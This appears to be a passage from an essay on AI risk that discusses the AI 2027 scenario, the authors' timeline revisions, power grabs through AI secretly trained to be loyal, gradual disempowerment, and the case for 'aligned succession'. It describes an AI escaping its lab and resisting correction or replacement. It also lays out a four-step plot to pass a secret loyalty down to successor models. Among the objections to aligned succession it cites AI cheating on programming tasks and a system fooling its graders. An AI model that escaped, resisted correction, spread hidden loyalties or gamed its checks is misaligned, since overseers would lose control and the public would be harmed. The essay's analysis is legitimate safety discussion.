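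However, one AI without hostile drives may not be enough to keep humanity safe, because it can build a dangerous successor by mistake. Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone, and it tries to align Agent-4 with the Spec. It fails partly because it can't reliably tell whether it has succeeded, and partly because the people in charge won't accept a less capable system.

If Agent-4 keeps its drives but can't align Agent-5, staying at OpenBrain would only bring its replacement closer. Lifland thought an AI in this position would have its best reason to escape, even though it would probably lose a race against the AIs still inside the companies. An escape might give people an earlier warning, but the escaped AI would have little to lose.

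If Sable could align a successor, it would no longer need damaged specialists. It could build a smarter version of itself and leave the rest to that system. People would have less time to respond and would face a more capable opponent by the time they noticed anything.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* have revised

Most of the published revisions concern dates. When the scenario appeared, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match or beat people at almost everything, though their median estimates were later. They moved those medians later over the following months, then earlier again in 2026.

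Kokotajlo gave the new figures in April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They are estimates of when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Programming agents had improved faster than they expected. Events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and at that rate an automated coder would also arrive in 2028.

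*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates slightly closer. The project's later forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 matches the original story, in which OpenBrain has one that August.

These updates don't make the story's account of drives any more likely, because faster progress in programming is little evidence of what an AI will want. Lifland told AXRP he was "generally confused" about how likely alignment was to go well.

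The AI Futures Project recommended neither ending of *AI 2027*, but it has since published a plan it does recommend, *AI 2040*. In that plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, by ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also make laboratories more open and spread power across more companies and countries. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the present course won't provide it.

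Like the shorter waits that Amodei and others have proposed, a ten-year delay would work best if no AI tried to get around it.

### Harm from AI that does as it is told

An AI without drives leaves the question of whose orders it follows. The AI Futures Project describes how a few people could use obedient AI to seize power:

1. An executive, perhaps with help from the security team, secretly trains the company's AI to be loyal to them while it appears to serve everyone.
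2. They order the AI to build the same loyalty into its successor, which does the same for the next.
3. The government and the army adopt these systems because they work so well.
4. The group uses them to carry out a coup, rig elections or outmanoeuvre its opponents.

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. A group with a loyal AI workforce would need far fewer people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a 2025 report about this danger.

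An intelligence explosion makes such a plot easier because it gives a few people control of the most powerful systems and leaves outsiders little time to notice. In the slowdown ending, the president forces five trailing American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computers, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials then controls the AI. Even if nobody plots, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* predicts that successful alignment would leave power with a few dozen technology leaders and officials, an outcome it calls "technofeudalism".

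The safeguards in *AI 2027* include letting every committee member read the others' conversations with the AI, and changing the Spec so that OpenBrain's AIs won't help anyone alter a future AI's goals without approval. The Spec change is a limited form of goal preservation. An AI with no tendency to preserve its goals would accept a secret loyalty as readily as any other instruction, but one that resisted every change would also resist legitimate correction. Developers would need an AI that can tell authorised changes from unauthorised ones, which may be hard if the person who authorises changes is the one trying to add a secret loyalty.

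Outsiders could misuse an AI without controlling the company that built it. In the scenario, testers retrain a cheaper version of Agent-3 and find it alarmingly good at helping amateurs develop biological weapons. It is fairly safe on OpenBrain's servers, where it resists attempts to get around its safeguards. But anyone who stole its weights could retrain it the same way, and an AI with no aims of its own would have no reason to resist.

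People could also lose influence without anyone plotting against them or breaking the law. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

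The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depicts much of this process. By 2029, the government is on course to get nearly all its revenue from AI companies, as a poor country with huge oil reserves might get it from oil. Most people live comfortably on a basic income and ask an AI for advice about their lives. They would have little to bargain with if the people who control the AI stopped being generous.

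Each step in handing decisions to AI can look sensible at the time. Managers get better results when they let AI decide, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind others that don't. People could still order the AI to stop, but doing so would disrupt the economy more every year. Pausing an obedient AI is therefore most useful before the economy depends on it.

### The case for aligned succession

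If an AI can pass on its own goals, it might also be able to pass on the goals people gave it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that people need to align only the first AI that can pass on those goals. That AI would align a slightly more capable one, which would align the next, so no system would have to align something vastly smarter than itself.

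The first AI does not have to be trustworthy enough to rule the world. Suppose it reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. Developers could ask it to build an AI that reliably follows instructions on 24-month tasks, then ask that AI to build one they can trust with harder work. The weaker AI can check the stronger one if it has information the stronger one lacks. For example, it could ask the stronger AI forecasting questions about past events and withhold the answers.

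The essay calls this a "basin", meaning that an AI which starts close enough to following instructions will build successors that follow them better. Suppose the first AI departs from its instructions in 8% of important cases. After ten generations, that rate falls to about 0.9% if each generation cuts it by a fifth, but rises to about 50% if each raises it by a fifth. Aligned succession depends on whether the rate falls or rises, and in a fast takeoff it would change greatly before people could measure it.

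Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI before alignment is solved. The essay argues that thousands of AIs, each able to do a year's research, could solve alignment together. According to the essay, there is no strong reason to think that an AI trained to follow instructions on one-year tasks would stop following them on similar tasks.

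Several commenters found this too optimistic. One pointed out that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Programmers can catch that kind of cheating automatically, but it is much harder to check whether a piece of alignment research makes the next AI safer or just better at avoiding oversight. Another recalled a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't tell the difference. Graders could make the same mistake when judging an argument that an alignment plan will work.

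The successor may also think differently from the AI that researchers studied. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* includes the objection that a test on one mind predicts the behaviour of a smarter one only if the theory connecting them is right. Small steps from one AI to the next reduce this problem, but some steps may be large. Agent-5, for instance, is built on a largely new design.

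A partly aligned AI also might not pass on the values that people like. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI able to edit itself will fix whatever it regards as a flaw. If training had given it something like human curiosity, it might replace that with a more efficient way to calculate the value of information. Any traces of humane values could disappear in the same way, perhaps in an afternoon.

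The essay makes a good case that disaster is not nearly certain. It claims only that the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%. Its plan also allows the AI to have goals, as long as its drive to follow instructions is stronger than any conflicting drive.

The first AI in the chain may arrive fairly soon. If time horizons keep growing at the rate METR measured, they will reach a working year in a little under two years. But models would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, and this plan requires far greater reliability.

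Researchers could start testing the plan sooner, with shorter tasks. They could have a model train a slightly more capable one to follow instructions, then measure both on problems whose answers neither had seen. If errors fell over several rounds, including on work the models believed nobody would check, that would be evidence for the basin.
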